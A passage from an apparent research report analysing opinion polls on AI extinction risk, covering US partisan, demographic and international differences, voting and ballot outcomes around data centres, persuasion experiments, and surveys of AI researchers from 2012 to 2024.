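Nobody asked the same people why they had changed their minds, so any explanation of the dip rests on timing. The most likely explanation is that the warnings of spring 2023 faded from the news while people got used to chatbots that did nothing alarming. Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University supports this. The share of Americans who thought AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Two pollsters asking different questions therefore found a fall and a recovery of similar size. Pew's figure hardly moved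 in those years, perhaps because answers to a question about AI in daily life depend less on dramatic news.

Concern about extinction recovered in the first half of 2025, but other worries about AI grew too. YouGov (2025) reported that between March and June, the share of people who were very concerned rose by five points for each of four issues: deepfakes, dependence on technology, loss of human creativity and fewer face-to-face meetings. Concern about extinction rose by six points. Because these increases were so similar, the cause was probably a change in how people felt about AI in general rather than a new argument about extinction.

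Fear for one's own job does not seem to have driven the rise in concern about extinction. The share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, while that concern was rising. It was back at 41% in April 2026. About 35% of workers were worried about losing their own job or some of their pay at each reading from 2023 to 2025, and 36% were in 2026.

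YouGov's questionnaires have grown longer, which makes the results in the series harder to compare. In April 2026 the question about extinction was the thirtieth that YouGov reported, after others on harmful weapons, surveillance, conscious machines and the use of deadly force by military AI. Respondents who had read these first may have been more likely to say they were concerned than respondents in 2023, who answered three questions. If so, the real recovery is somewhat smaller than nine points.

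### Liberals and conservatives

The national share of people concerned that AI will end humanity is nearly the same as in 2023, but liberals are now more likely than conservatives to be concerned. In 2023, 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals were concerned. By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the figures were 44% for conservatives and 61% for liberals.

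Answers to Pew's question about AI in daily life followed a similar course. Republicans had been warier than Democrats since 2021, and in 2023, 59% of them were more concerned than excited, against 46% of Democrats. By June 2025, the shares were 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). The Democratic share had risen 20 points since 2021.

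The gap between the parties depends on the question asked. Each row of the table compares answers to the same question in the same survey, so figures can be compared within a row but not between rows. The Politico figures come from The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), which breaks them down by 2024 presidential vote, and the last row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

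| Survey and question | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025: more concerned than excited | 51% of Democrats | 50% of Republicans | 1 |
| YouGov, early 2026: concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans | 9 |
| YouGov, April 2026: concerned that AI will end the human race | 52% of Democrats | 48% of Republicans | 4 |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026: at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% of Harris voters | 61% of Trump voters | 11 |
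| YouGov, September 2026: concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 |
| YouGov, 18–21 September 2026: the risks of AI are very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | 24 |

The partisan gap is widest on how serious the risks of AI are in general, a question that can lead people to think about regulation. It disappears on the most extreme answer in Politico's poll, where 17% of both Harris and Trump voters thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. Nearly all the difference was in the next answer, "significant risk", which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose. CBS News, polling with YouGov in the same week as the poll that found the 24-point gap, concluded from its own questions that views of AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship".

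By contrast, a Fox News (2026) poll of registered voters, finished on 2 March, found that 58% of Republicans and 63% of very conservative voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 52% of all respondents. Fox asked about control and YouGov about extinction, and conservatives may respond more strongly to the idea of being ruled than to that of dying out. The party difference on such questions may also still have been small and unstable in the spring, with liberals becoming clearly more concerned only later in the year.

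Control of the White House may explain part of the shift. Donald Trump backs fast development of AI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In March 2025 Pew found that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. People with the same opinion of the technology can worry about it more or less depending on whether they trust the people in charge. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap opened when liberals became more worried about extinction, and conservatives did not become calmer about it when their party took office.

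### Age, sex, education and use of AI

YouGov's tables for April 2026 show how similar most groups are. The columns may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Group | Very concerned that AI will end the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | Not very or not at all concerned | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 16% | 45% | 40% | 16% |
| Women | 20% | 46% | 35% | 20% |
| Aged 18–29 | 15% | 43% | 35% | 22% |
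| Aged 30–44 | 18% | 43% | 38% | 19% |
| Aged 45–64 | 19% | 48% | 36% | 16% |
| Aged 65 and over | 17% | 44% | 41% | 15% |
| No college degree | 20% | 46% | 32% | 22% |
| College degree | 14% | 43% | 48% | 10% |
| Family income under $50,000 | 22% | 49% | 32% | 20% |
| Family income of $100,000 or more | 15% | 43% | 46% | 11% |

In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Three years later the two groups were equally concerned, because concern had fallen among the young and risen among the old. The groups are small (283 and 209 people in 2026), with margins of error of seven to nine points, but chance would not easily produce either change. YouGov's survey of 20,810 people had also found this strong effect of age in 2023.

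In summer 2023 Pew found the opposite pattern, with 61% of older Americans uneasy about AI in daily life, compared with 42% of younger ones, even though older people were the least likely to think AI would end the world. Young people were also more worried about extinction from any cause. In YouGov's poll, 62% of under-30s were concerned about humanity dying out, compared with 29% of over-65s, and 30% of under-30s thought it at least somewhat likely within ten years, compared with 13% of over-65s. Part of young people's apparent fear of AI was therefore pessimism about humanity's future in general.

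Men and women are equally likely to be concerned about extinction, but women are more pessimistic about AI in other ways. In April 2026, 39% of men and 23% of women expected AI to have positive effects on society, and more women than men said they were scared. Graduates and non-graduates are about equally likely to be concerned about extinction, but non-graduates are twice as likely to be unsure. Nearly half of graduates are unconcerned, compared with a third of non-graduates. The pattern by income is similar.

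Ethnic groups also differ more in how many people are very concerned than in how many are concerned at all. In YouGov's April 2026 tables, 43% of white, 45% of Black and 47% of Hispanic Americans were very or somewhat concerned, but 14%, 25% and 27% were *very* concerned. The two minority groups had about 150 respondents each, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the gap in the *very* concerned share is large enough that it is probably real.

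Surprisingly, concern has been higher among people with more experience of AI. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. The two groups worried almost equally about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so frequent users were not simply more anxious about everything. In late 2024, 49% of people who claimed to know a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of people overall.

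Using AI probably caused little or none of this fear. Early users in 2023 were younger than other people, and the young were then the most worried about extinction. Early users had probably also read more about AI, including the warnings. YouGov published no breakdown by both use and age.

General opinion of AI shows the opposite pattern. In June and July 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 29% of heavy users expected AI to affect the United States negatively over ten years, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. The two findings are compatible, since someone impressed by a chatbot may expect great benefits and also take seriously the idea that a much stronger system could be dangerous, while someone who has never tried one may consider AI a nuisance that will never amount to much. YouGov asked the broader question of whether people were concerned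 that some technology would end the human race, and found that 43% of those who had worked in the technology industry were, compared with 41% of all adults.

All these characteristics together predict very little about how concerned a person is. In *Study Report*, published by the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. describes a survey of 403 Americans in October 2025. They rated sixteen worries about AI, from low-quality content and lost jobs to superintelligence, on a scale from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Twelve traits, including age, sex, education, income, religion, politics and knowledge of AI, together explained 8% of the variation in people's average ratings. Only being a woman and being spiritual made a noticeable difference, and both effects were small.

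To see how little 8% is, suppose one had to guess a stranger's score. Without any information, the best guess is the average for everybody. With all twelve traits, the typical error of the guess shrinks by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1-0.08} = 0.96$$

or 4%. Even this is generous. Twelve traits that had nothing to do with worry would, by luck alone, appear to explain about 3% of the variation in a sample of 403.

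The study measured concern as the average of sixteen worries, only a few of them about catastrophe, so a trait could still predict fear of extinction in particular. Politics is the obvious candidate. Travis M. found no link between ideology and overall concern, and wrote that concern about AI had not become political "yet". Eleven months later, YouGov found the 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives on extinction. Both results may be right, because liberals may have changed their views in the meantime, or may differ from conservatives on extinction but not on other worries such as spam.

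People who rated one of the sixteen worries high also tended to rate the others high. The average correlation was 0.48, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. This helps to explain why YouGov's figure for extinction rises and falls with its figure for AI's general effects.

### Other countries

Comparing countries is harder than comparing years, because translation changes a question and people in different places use answer scales differently. The widest survey with one question is Pew's, which covered 25 countries in spring 2025. A median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. The question did not mention extinction, but it is the best available measure of unease,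 and the results suggest that American polls are an unreliable guide to opinion worldwide.

Politico's poll of September 2026 surveyed 12,407 adults in six countries, and support for pausing AI development was almost certainly similar in five of them: 50.8% in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France, 47.7% in the United States and 45.1% in Germany. 72news.ru, a Russian news site, presented these figures as the shares who saw the risks of uncontrolled AI. However, 63% of the Americans polled saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and the 47.7% nearly matches the 48% of Americans who wanted a pause, as The Blaze reported. For Spain, the site gave the share who wanted development to continue, 39.8%, which can't be compared with the other figures.

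Evidence on Chinese opinion comes mainly from survey questions about AI's benefits. In the 2024 edition of an international survey by Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39% of Americans. Ipsos surveyed people online, and its Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Some respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. These problems could explain part of the 44-point gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it. Even so, the figure does not show that Chinese people are unafraid of a catastrophe, because people can be enthusiastic about AI and still fear extinction, as frequent users in America showed in 2023.

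### Did September 2026 raise fear or attention?

Coxon's resignation and the warnings that followed reached many people. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Measuring whether the news also frightened them requires polls that asked the same question before and after it.

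In one such item, from Reuters/Ipsos, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society was 36% in August and 39% in September, the highest since the series began in March. The Straits Times gives a margin of error of three points for the September poll. If the August poll was about as large, the margin for the change is a little over four points, so the rise could equally be real or due to chance. If real, it would amount to about eight million of the country's roughly 265 million adults.

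Since April 2025, Quinnipiac has asked whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% in the first poll to 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026, trend tables). At the end of September, after three weeks of headlines about extinction, the poll found that 53% expected more harm and 34% expected more good, the same share expecting more good as in March.

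Most of the movement had therefore happened earlier, and much of it came from people making up their minds. Between April 2025 and March 2026 the share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%, which could account for seven of the eleven points by which pessimism grew. Expectations about work changed even more, with the share who thought AI would reduce job opportunities rising from 56% to 70% over the same eleven months. By the time of Coxon's warning, the public had already turned against AI for other reasons.

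Annenberg, a third pollster, interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,241 of them again in June and July, so both rounds ended before the resignation. The share who expected AI's impact on the country to be negative went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. Among those interviewed twice, the average change was also too small to distinguish from zero. Some people did change their answers, and the correlation between a person's two answers was 0.64. Poll results can therefore shift by two or three points without a major event, which is a reason not to read much into the Reuters/Ipsos rise.

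Opinion about AI can change quickly, though. In the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in Annenberg's survey. A change that large after Coxon's post would have been noticeable in the September polls, but neither Reuters/Ipsos nor Quinnipiac found one.

The questions asked both before and after the warnings were about AI's effects in general, while the warnings were about extinction. A person like Ruth, who already thought AI was bad for daily life, could not give a more pessimistic answer on Quinnipiac's scale however much Coxon's post alarmed her. Fear of extinction could therefore have risen without showing in the published series. YouGov described concerns as "rising quickly" in its report on the survey of 18–21 September. If conservatives stayed at 44% while liberals rose 19 points to 61%, the national figure should have risen too.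 Liberals are roughly a quarter of American adults, so their rise alone would add nearly five points. But in April 2026 the national figure was 45%, no higher than in 2023, so either moderates had become less concerned by then or a good part of the liberals' rise came after April.

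## Whether public fear turns into votes, action and changed minds

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI could threaten humanity, but few name it among the issues that matter most to them. The best evidence on this gap is *The Argument*'s poll of June 2026, because the same 3,008 registered voters answered questions about both extinction and their priorities.

### Believing in extinction and ranking it

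Jain reported that 27% of voters in that poll thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, though the figure depends heavily on the question's wording. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

| | AI among top two issues | AI not among top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks extinction from AI is likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
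| Does not think so, or is unsure | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

Voters who expected extinction were slightly more likely than others to name AI as a top issue (about 7% against 5% to 6%). A third of those who named AI expected extinction, against 27% of everyone else. About 2% of voters gave both answers, while 1.6% would have done so if the answers were unrelated.

Rounding makes these comparisons uncertain. Each published percentage may be off by half a point, so the share who gave both answers could be anywhere from 1% to 3%, and the share of AI-focused voters who expect extinction could be between 15% and 55%. Only about 180 people in the sample named AI, so the margin of error would be about seven points even if the percentages were exact. The data therefore fit anything from a slightly negative link between expecting extinction and prioritizing AI to a fairly strong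 positive one. The main result holds despite the rounding, since at least 88% of the voters who thought AI was likely to end humanity did not put it among their two top issues.

A question that lets voters name only two issues misses anyone who ranks AI third. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* used a longer list. The firm tests campaign messages for their effect on support for Democrats. In its online survey of 8,559 people in January 2026, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, but it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue.

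Both surveys took place before Coxon resigned in September. The midterm elections on 3 November tested whether the autumn's warnings had changed people's priorities.

### What voters said in November 2026

Polls about the election seem to contradict each other. Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that when the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people after the election what had driven their vote, AI came last with 1%. But in NBC News' exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, Nazzaro and Frazin reported in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

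Cygnal compared AI with other issues that might drive a vote, while NBC had voters rate data centres. A Reuters/Ipsos poll taken just before the election used both methods on one sample. In *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026), 48% of registered voters named the cost of living as their top issue, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration, leaving 13% for all other subjects combined. Yet 42% of the same voters said that limiting data centre construction was very important or the most important issue.

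NBC and Reuters/Ipsos also asked about data centres rather than AI itself. Mills counts 41 local ballot contests over data centres. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed them and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped construction. The side favouring development won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

Some of this opposition could come from fear of AI itself. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey that asked 1,000 American adults to explain, in their own words, why they felt as they did about a data centre in their community. The environment came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility bills in 10%. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, such as the respondent who wanted AI "proven safe" before anyone deployed it at massive scale. Even if everyone in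 that last group had extinction in mind, which is very unlikely, they would be about one in eight respondents.

When pollsters give people a list of reasons, the percentages are larger and electricity bills rank higher. In a Quinnipiac poll of March 2026, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). Few people wrote about their electricity bills unprompted, but many chose that reason when they saw it listed.

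Jobs are a bigger concern when people talk about AI than when they talk about data centres. According to Mills, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told a *Newsweek* panel that young union members in Michigan were afraid for the careers they had just begun. He thought voters felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control", rather than being angry about any specific thing AI had done. Participants in focus groups run by Cygnal called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance.

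People's stated reasons may still understate their fear of AI. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke on the same panel, believed that wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw the facilities. A resident who dislikes AI for several reasons also has cause to talk about water at a planning meeting, because a town council can act on it. But too few people in these surveys volunteered extinction for the researchers to give it a category. Most of the 23% were probably voting about bills, land and water, some about jobs, and few about extinction.

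### What people want done

When pollsters ask directly about AI policy, large majorities want more control over AI. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do, and 47% chose slowing down while 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. In the same poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 91% thought it important that the United States establish guardrails.

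CBS News polled Americans in the same month and concluded that they wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Very few wanted a complete stop, far fewer than Quinnipiac's 30%. Unlike the CBS option, Quinnipiac's included a condition that would end the stop, and someone who chose it may have imagined an inspection lasting a few months.

| Pollster | Date | Policy or opinion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
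| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated | 30% |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Slow down | 47% |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if slower | 86% |
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | Very or extremely important that government keeps AI under human control | about 80% |

The last two rows come from a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half thought it was highly important to compete with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was moving too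 fast.

Campaign groups report similar majorities for stronger measures. The AI Policy Institute, which lobbies for AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 whether they agreed with three statements. In the institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 82% wanted companies to prove that they can control AI smarter than people before they build it. Republicans were only five points less likely than Democrats to want the off switch. These figures are probably too high, because respondents tend to agree with statements, especially ones that mention no trade-off. Quinnipiac's 86% for safety standards is firmer evidence, because its question mentioned a trade-off.

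Support for a policy is a poor guide to how many votes it will win. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reported that nearly three-quarters of voters in Quinnipiac's September poll said they were more likely to back a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails. Five weeks later, 1% told Cygnal that AI had driven their vote. The Quinnipiac question invites people to imagine two candidates who are otherwise alike. Ruth, the dental hygienist, would choose the one who favours guardrails, but the candidates on her actual ballot also disagree about housing and belong to different parties.

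Few Americans told AP-NORC that either party had an advantage in handling AI, although 67% disapproved of Trump's record on it. A voter who cares about AI but sees no difference between the parties on it will vote based on other issues.

### Petitions, protests and everyday use

Far fewer people act specifically on the fear of catastrophe than express it. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called on laboratories to pause for six months, collected more than 30,000 signatures. The institute's statement of October 2025, which called for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, collected more than 100,000. That month the institute also published a survey in which just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Even if every signatory of the statement had been American, they would have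 made up fewer than one in a thousand American adults.

Signing a petition is easy, but people have to hear of it first, so the gap partly reflects publicity. Protesting takes more effort than signing. In June 2025 about 60 people joined a demonstration by the campaign group PauseAI outside Google DeepMind's office in London, and that September Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Donations are a poor measure of public commitment because a few wealthy people, including Musk in 2015, have long supplied most of the money for work on AI catastrophe.

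More people are using AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), published in March, 51% of Americans said they had used it to research something they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025. Pessimism about AI grew over the same months. Together, these trends show that people keep their opinion of the technology apart from their daily habits. Using a chatbot is not evidence that someone's worry is insincere, since one person's abstention would not slow development.

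### Experiments on changing minds

Campaigners hope more people would act if they heard the arguments. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, answered objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for about 35, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and afterwards.

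About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Both surveys asked how probable it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. Of the 89, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and six moved down. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the average, using the midpoint of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

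| How much people had heard of the arguments before | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' views changed the most. The ten experts are too few to show a trend, since their 20% is only two people. The share of the audience who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%.

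The audience had chosen to attend a lecture about extinction, and 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk should be a global priority. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker argue for a danger may feel pressure to report a greater danger. People who disliked the talk may also have left without filling in the second survey, since 40 people who took the first survey had no matching second one.

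The study also had no control group, meaning similar people who answer the same questions twice without hearing the talk. With one, the effect of the event would be

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{audience}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{control}}$$

If a control group had risen by two points because the first survey had set them thinking, the talk would account for about four of the audience's six points. The contrast between newcomers and experts suggests that the arguments had some effect, since both groups should feel pressure to please a speaker, though experts may feel it less.

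Opinions shift less among people who have not come to hear an argument. The research group AI Impacts tested arguments about AI risk on about 570 people. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, an automated digest, participants who read counterarguments alongside the arguments lowered their estimate of the danger more often than they raised it. Without counterarguments, the average estimate rose by 1.3%. Whether people typed a number, moved a slider or clicked a button significantly affected both their first estimate and how far they moved it, which suggests that their beliefs were not very firm.

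Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim, made by critics such as the Royal Society, that talk of distant dangers distracts from present ones. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harm or a benefit. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they saw.

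This is good evidence that individual readers don't have a fixed amount of worry. But the critics were also talking about legislators, journalists and funders, whose time and money are limited, and an experiment on readers cannot show how those groups set their priorities.

Political professionals test messages too, though mostly about work. Blue Rose Research combined experiments from January 2025 to March 2026 that measured how much each of more than 1,000 short videos raised support for Democrats. Videos that attacked big companies over AI did better than those on other topics. Its example script warns of AI eliminating 75% of jobs within five years and promises a guaranteed new job, but does not mention extinction.

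Researchers who assign messages at random, as Hoes and Gilardi did, can be confident that the message caused the difference in answers, but they learn much less about what happens next. An answer given minutes after reading a headline may have faded in a month, and people outside an experiment also hear opposing arguments. Annenberg's interviews showed that people's answers about AI change over four months even without an experiment. Someone whose estimate rises from 10% to 15% might also rank AI no higher among the issues she cares about. To find out whether persuasion changes behaviour, researchers would have to contact both groups again months later and ask which issues they rank highest and what they have done.

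### Why so few people put it first

The simplest explanation for the low ranking is that other problems are more pressing. In December 2025, 61% of Americans told Blue Rose Research that their lives had become less affordable in the past year. Someone who cannot pay the electricity bill can sensibly put it ahead of a catastrophe she thinks quite likely, especially when she can name only two issues.

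Distance in time may add to this. Voters polled by *The Argument* could call extinction likely while thinking of their great-grandchildren. In 2023 Rethink Priorities found that far fewer Americans took extinction from AI seriously over ten years than over fifty. Jain argued that danger stays theoretical to voters until they see AI affect their own lives. As evidence, he noted that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. He compared this with abortion, where polls had not shown how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. If Jain is right, concern about AI could turn into votes quickly after a visible disaster, with little warning from earlier polls.

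Others may believe in the danger but see nothing they can do. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who brought up *The Terminator* when AP-NORC's pollsters asked him about AI, told the Los Angeles Times, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. The Future of Life Institute's survey also found that Americans saw the development of advanced AI as inevitable. Helplessness is a better explanation for why people don't protest than for why they don't name AI as an issue, since people name plenty of problems they cannot solve. But when ballot contests gave voters a direct say over a particular building in their own county, they used it in 40 of 41 places.

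The remaining possibility is that many people do not believe in extinction the way they believe that rents are high. They may find the statement plausible and agree when a pollster reads it out, then not think of it again until the next survey. Blue Rose Research's polling on jobs supports this explanation. In March 2026, 52% of people were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year, and 56% were concerned about losing one in the next year *because of AI*. Losing a job because of AI cannot be more likely than losing a job for any reason, so some of the 56% were reacting to the mention of AI rather than estimating a danger.

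Shallow belief and more pressing problems probably explain most of the gap. If the 27% held their view firmly, they should name AI as a priority at least somewhat more often than others, even if many of them have high bills, yet they were hardly more likely to do so. But a firm believer might also leave AI off her list because she expects extinction in 2150 or thinks nothing can prevent it. A pollster could tell these groups apart by asking people who call extinction likely when they expect it and whether anybody could prevent it, then asking a month later whether they still think it is likely.

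## What surveys of AI researchers have found

Few AI researchers have studied AI catastrophe closely. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, only 10% said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. Their opinions are still useful, because they know how AI systems work and have watched them improve. The research group AI Impacts, which ran that survey, has surveyed the field four times since 2016, and each time the typical researcher put the probability of an outcome like human extinction at 5% or 10%. Yet when a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers in 2024 what one thing about AI worried them most, only 3% named existential risk.

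### Two early surveys

Donald Michie's 1972 questionnaire asked about a "take-over" without defining it. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, was more precise. It defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents had to assume that such a machine will exist at some point, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

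| Group | Invited | Replied | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 (65%) | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 (10%) | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 100 | 29 (29%) | 8% |
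| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 18% |

The overall figure of 18% owes a lot to who replied. The people at the conferences on general intelligence were a fifth of those invited but 42% of those who answered, and they were the most worried. If each group counts in proportion to the number of people invited, the average is

$$\frac{88 \times 18 + 111 \times 24 + 250 \times 6 + 100 \times 8}{549} \approx 12\%$$

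Even the 12% figure applies only to this mixture of groups. The 8% among the most-cited authors is a better guide to the field, though it comes from 29 people. A few high answers could also have raised it, because it is a mean, and Müller and Bostrom gave no medians for this question.

The invitation may also have put sceptics off. It told the most-cited authors that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book, whose subtitle included the word "Dangers". Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had spoken at the first conference, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then wrote personally to 28 people who had not replied and got three answers. Those three expected advanced AI no later than the others did, but they were too few to show whether sceptics had stayed away, and the comparison did not cover views on the dangers.

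Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, doubted that these results reflected what leading researchers thought. In March 2016 AAAI sent a one-question poll on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it honours for long and significant contributions. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 (41%) replied. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

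In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe objected that Etzioni's poll had asked only about timing. Russell, one of the best-known worriers in the field, had himself ticked "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's conclusion that the experts saw no threat counted him as unworried. He and Dafoe added that the same answers would support the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. They also noted that more than half of the most-cited authors in the earlier survey had given at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. Etzioni's poll had a better response rate than most surveys of the field, but it contains no evidence about risk.

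### The AI Impacts surveys, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has asked almost identical questions in each of its surveys, which makes them the only long series on what researchers think about catastrophe. It defines high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Like them, it asks respondents to assume that this will happen and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives the 2016 medians as 20% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction.

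In 2022 the group added a question asking for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is very close to this report's definition of an AI catastrophe.

AI Impacts collected answers for the next round after 2023 in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, the month of Coxon's resignation. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The table shows how answers to the general extinction question have changed.

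| | Summer 2022 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 738 | 2,778 | 2,052 |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Median probability of extinction or similar | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability | 16% | 16% | 18% |
| Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |

The median answer doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, although opinion changed only slightly. People like round numbers, so many researchers answer 5% or 10% and few answer 7%, and a small shift in answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. In 2023, 47% of the answers to this question were 10% or higher. In 2024, 51% of the answers to the three versions of the question were 10% or higher. The mean rose by only two percentage points.

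Even that small rise could come from a change in who replied, because the response rate fell by a third. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 replies. It thinks researchers at frontier companies are underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences where it finds people to invite. The answers also predate the models of 2025 and 2026, so they can't show what researchers think now.

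In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. A newer survey suggests that opinion has moved since. Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The first survey asked about hope and the second about policy, so the difference between their results doesn't measure how much opinion has changed.

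### The 2023 survey in detail

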